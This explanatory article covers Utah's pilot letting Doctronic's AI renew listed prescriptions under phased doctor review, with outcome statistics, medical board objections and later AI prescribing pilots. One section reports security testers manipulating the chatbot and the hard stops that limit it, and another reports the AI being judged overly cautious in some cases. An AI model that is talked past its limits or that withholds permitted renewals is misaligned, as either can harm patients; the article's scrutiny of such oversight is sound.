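Whoever writes a permitted-task list can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what evidence would justify adding a task. For example, the clothing shop could test its assistant on 300 typical questions about washing clothes before letting customers ask them. If none of the answers would ruin a garment, the shop can be about 95% confident that the rate of such answers is below 1%, provided the test questions resemble what customers ask. The shop should also decide how many complaints would lead it to remove the task, before the sales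 department comes to rely on it.

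## Utah's list of prescriptions that AI may renew

When Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions, it set out in advance the stages the system must pass before working with less supervision. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors. Doctronic signed an agreement with the state in October 2025, and the system went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026). The state announced it on 6 January 2026.

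Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise renewals. But its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time, to test whether the rule should change. The agency that enforces the rule must agree. The Division of Professional Licensing promised not to penalise Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, as long as the company kept to its agreement.

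### What the AI may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed despite its title, allows Doctronic's AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew any drug that isn't on the attached list. The list has 192 numbered entries, though published accounts usually give 190 or 191.

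The list ranges from vitamin D and melatonin to contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. It leaves out controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids that the law restricts because people misuse them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Doctors and pharmacists who reviewed the list for the state recommended removing several more drugs, and those came off before launch.

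A renewal works like this:

1. The patient creates an account, proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. Doctronic's software matches the name and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. If a newer prescription has a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent tests and changes in health.
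4. The AI sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It has to pass on cases that are complicated, contain conflicting information or suggest that the drug is causing a problem.

Doctronic must also tell the pharmacist that the renewal came from an AI system. The pharmacist or the patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

### Counting the first 250

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases:

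| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Under the signed agreement, doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients in total. Some early accounts wrongly reported this as the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, but that description has since become roughly right. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. Moving to phase 2 still requires the office's approval.

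The new rule is much safer. Five of the 192 entries are drugs that prevent blood clots. If patients had asked for every drug equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 renewals would have been for these five drugs, and the AI could then have started renewing them without a doctor approving each renewal first. Under the new rule, doctors first check 250 renewals of these drugs. If they find no serious errors, the state can be about 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 1.2%, provided later patients resemble the early ones.

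It is less clear how well the AI has to do. The office says that the AI in its pilots ordinarily has to agree with doctors at a specified rate before a pilot advances. But the agreement Doctronic signed lists that rate among the things to measure without setting a pass mark. Choosing the pass mark after seeing the results would make it easier to approve a system that everyone already expects to advance.

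### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| The AI's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 720 | 655 (91%) | 65 (wanted more information) |
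| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 (69%) | 87 (thought it overly cautious) |

Doctronic's own doctors made these judgements, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which warns that the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. This figure is biased in the AI's favor, because the second doctor saw only the disputed renewals and so could overturn the first doctor's objections but not the approvals. Doctronic could get a fairer figure by giving the second doctor a mix of approved and disputed renewals without saying which were which.

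A more useful comparison is how often doctors agree with each other. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed among themselves, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. This is encouraging, but the doctors judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, the doctor might not have known to ask about it.

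A doctor also had to approve every renewal during these months, so the results don't show how patients fare when nobody checks first. If the AI performs the same way in phase 2, about 65 renewals per 1,000 requests will reach a pharmacy before a doctor reviews them, even though the doctor would have wanted more information first. Most of these would probably do no harm, since the second doctor usually agreed with the AI. But some might cause harm, and a patient could take the pills for days before the review.

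Asked about the 87 overly cautious decisions, Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. The state welcomed the caution and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. The state's position is safer, because a change that lets more of those 87 requests through could also let through some of the 193 that doctors thought the AI was right to pass on. The earlier reviews would then be weaker evidence about the system patients were using.

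### What the chatbot says and what the software permits

In March 2026, outside security testers reported that a hostile user could manipulate Doctronic's chatbot. The company replied that the chatbot cannot alter the list of drugs.

That reply depends on the difference between what the chatbot writes and the prescriptions Doctronic sends. If a user persuades the chatbot that it may supply opioids, it might write that it has approved some. But a pharmacy won't dispense them without a prescription from Doctronic, and a permission layer can block prescriptions for any drug that isn't on the list.

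The state's own assessment was similar. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that the system may be vulnerable to attack. The office concluded that the system's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and that "hard stops" prevent it from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

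This is a good answer to the worry about opioids, but a fixed list doesn't prevent bad advice in the chat or screen out patients who should no longer take a listed drug. Someone who wants more apixaban, a blood thinner, can deny having had any bleeding, and an honest patient can forget to mention it. In phase 1 a doctor might notice, but the doctor relies partly on the answers the patient gave the AI.

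### Is a renewal low-stakes?

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every refill requires clinical judgement. A doctor may need to adjust the dose, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and confirm that the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without these checks can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

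The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal, the AI made its own medical assessment each time, and patients had to see a clinician at regular intervals. But doctors review every renewal only in phase 1. The board's objection matters most in phase 3, when doctors would review at most a tenth of renewals.

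The office made a better argument in its May memo, which compared the AI with how people get renewals now. Many renewals don't work the way the board said they should. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

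But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded that the comparison has limits. A local pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Past test results also matter most for long-term conditions, and Surescripts doesn't contain those results. It would show that a patient collected a blood pressure drug in March, but not that their kidneys have since got worse.

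The office considered requiring access to each patient's health record, or a free video visit if the record wasn't available. It decided this would exclude too many people, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic instead encourage patients to share their records or accept a free visit, and note the reason when they declined. This keeps the service open to people who have trouble seeing a doctor, but the AI will probably have the least information about them.

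Refusing a renewal can also do harm. The memo cites research associating missed medicine with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription filled. If the same share applies to deaths, this difficulty accounts for about 37,500 a year. Faster renewals could prevent only some of them, because Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, and an association doesn't prove that missed doses caused every death. About three months into the pilot, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

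The clothing shop's assistant can refuse a doubtful request with little harm, but refusing to renew a prescription can be as dangerous as renewing it. A patient who runs out of a blood thinner can have a stroke, and one who keeps taking it after internal bleeding starts can die. Renewing a blood thinner is routine but isn't low-stakes, as renewing vitamin D is, so the stakes of "renewing prescriptions" depend on the drug and the patient. Passing doubtful cases to a doctor reduces both dangers if the doctor responds before the pills run out.

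### Drugs removed and drugs the company wants to add

The office used the same memo to propose stricter treatment of several drugs, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about them:

| Drug | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heart rhythms | Remove it, along with similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, new painkillers and medical procedures before each refill, and send any "yes" to a doctor; require current test results and regular doctors' reviews |
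| Short, tapering courses of steroids | No renewal by the AI alone |
| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | A doctor's visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

These conditions are sensible, but they show that the original list was less strict than its description. It was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory tests, yet the office now wanted test results for several drugs on it. The office's proposal for clot-preventing drugs also covered three drugs rather than the whole class, so it left out ticagrelor, which the original list puts in the same class.

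Flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills, have since come off the list. Outsiders needed only a few months to find drugs that earlier reviewers had let through. The state could remove them easily because the agreement names each drug. If the agreement had permitted "routine renewals" instead, the state would have had to argue with the company about whether flecainide was routine.

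Doctronic, by contrast, wants to expand the list. Pavelle called the first version "very conservative" and hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, a class that includes popular weight-loss medicines, once the system has proved safe. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned in a commentary reported by TechTarget that companies may be able to change an AI tool significantly after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again.

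The agreement offers some protection against that, because Doctronic can't add a drug by itself and any change to the agreement requires a signed amendment. It gives less protection against changes to the AI, such as tuning it to approve more renewals of drugs already on the list. The state would see the effect in Doctronic's monthly reports, which must include how often the AI approves requests and how often doctors agree.

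Mello also thought the contract was unclear about who pays if a mistake injures someone. Doctronic's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure against it or self-insure. A company that has to pay for injuries has more reason to keep risky drugs off its list.

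### From renewals to first prescriptions

In April, the state reassured the medical board partly by saying that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions. By October, Utah had approved another company's AI to do so. Nolla Health's app can diagnose acne in adults and prescribe topical treatments such as creams, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It doesn't cover severe acne or offer pills. The company says the app uses photographs of the face and structured medical information, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance.

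Nolla's pilot also has three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, a doctor reviews the prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them. In the last stage, doctors review a weekly sample. Even if the first 100 prescriptions are all sound, the state can be only about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. Nolla says clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

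A first prescription lacks a safeguard that renewals have. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* points out that a renewal patient has taken the medicine before and that a licensed professional chose it. Nolla's AI has to make the diagnosis itself. But wrongly prescribing an acne cream will usually do much less harm than wrongly prescribing a blood thinner. The state gave AI a harder kind of task while keeping the likely harm fairly low, which is a better way to expand than adding riskier drugs to Doctronic's list.

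Utah approved two other pilots at about the same time. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise and care plans for women. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually operate without a person reviewing each decision. The state had already authorised Legion Health to renew drugs for mental health conditions. Each company may do only the tasks it was approved for, but together the pilots have moved well beyond renewals in less than a year.

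The office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. It has so far kept controlled substances, emergency care and unstable patients out of its prescribing pilots, but says that "nothing is excluded forever".

Federal law could still stop the expansion. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and questioned whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene in the renewal programme. The agency could change that position.

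It is unclear whether Doctronic's agreement with Utah is still in force in December 2026. About seven months into the pilot, doctors were still approving every renewal. The 12-month agreement was due to end in late October, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it does not renew automatically and that the office must decide whether to continue it. The office's list of changes to the contract includes the new way of counting to 250 and the removal of the two drugs, but no extension. If the agreement ended on time, Doctronic's final report, including any harm to patients, was due by late November.
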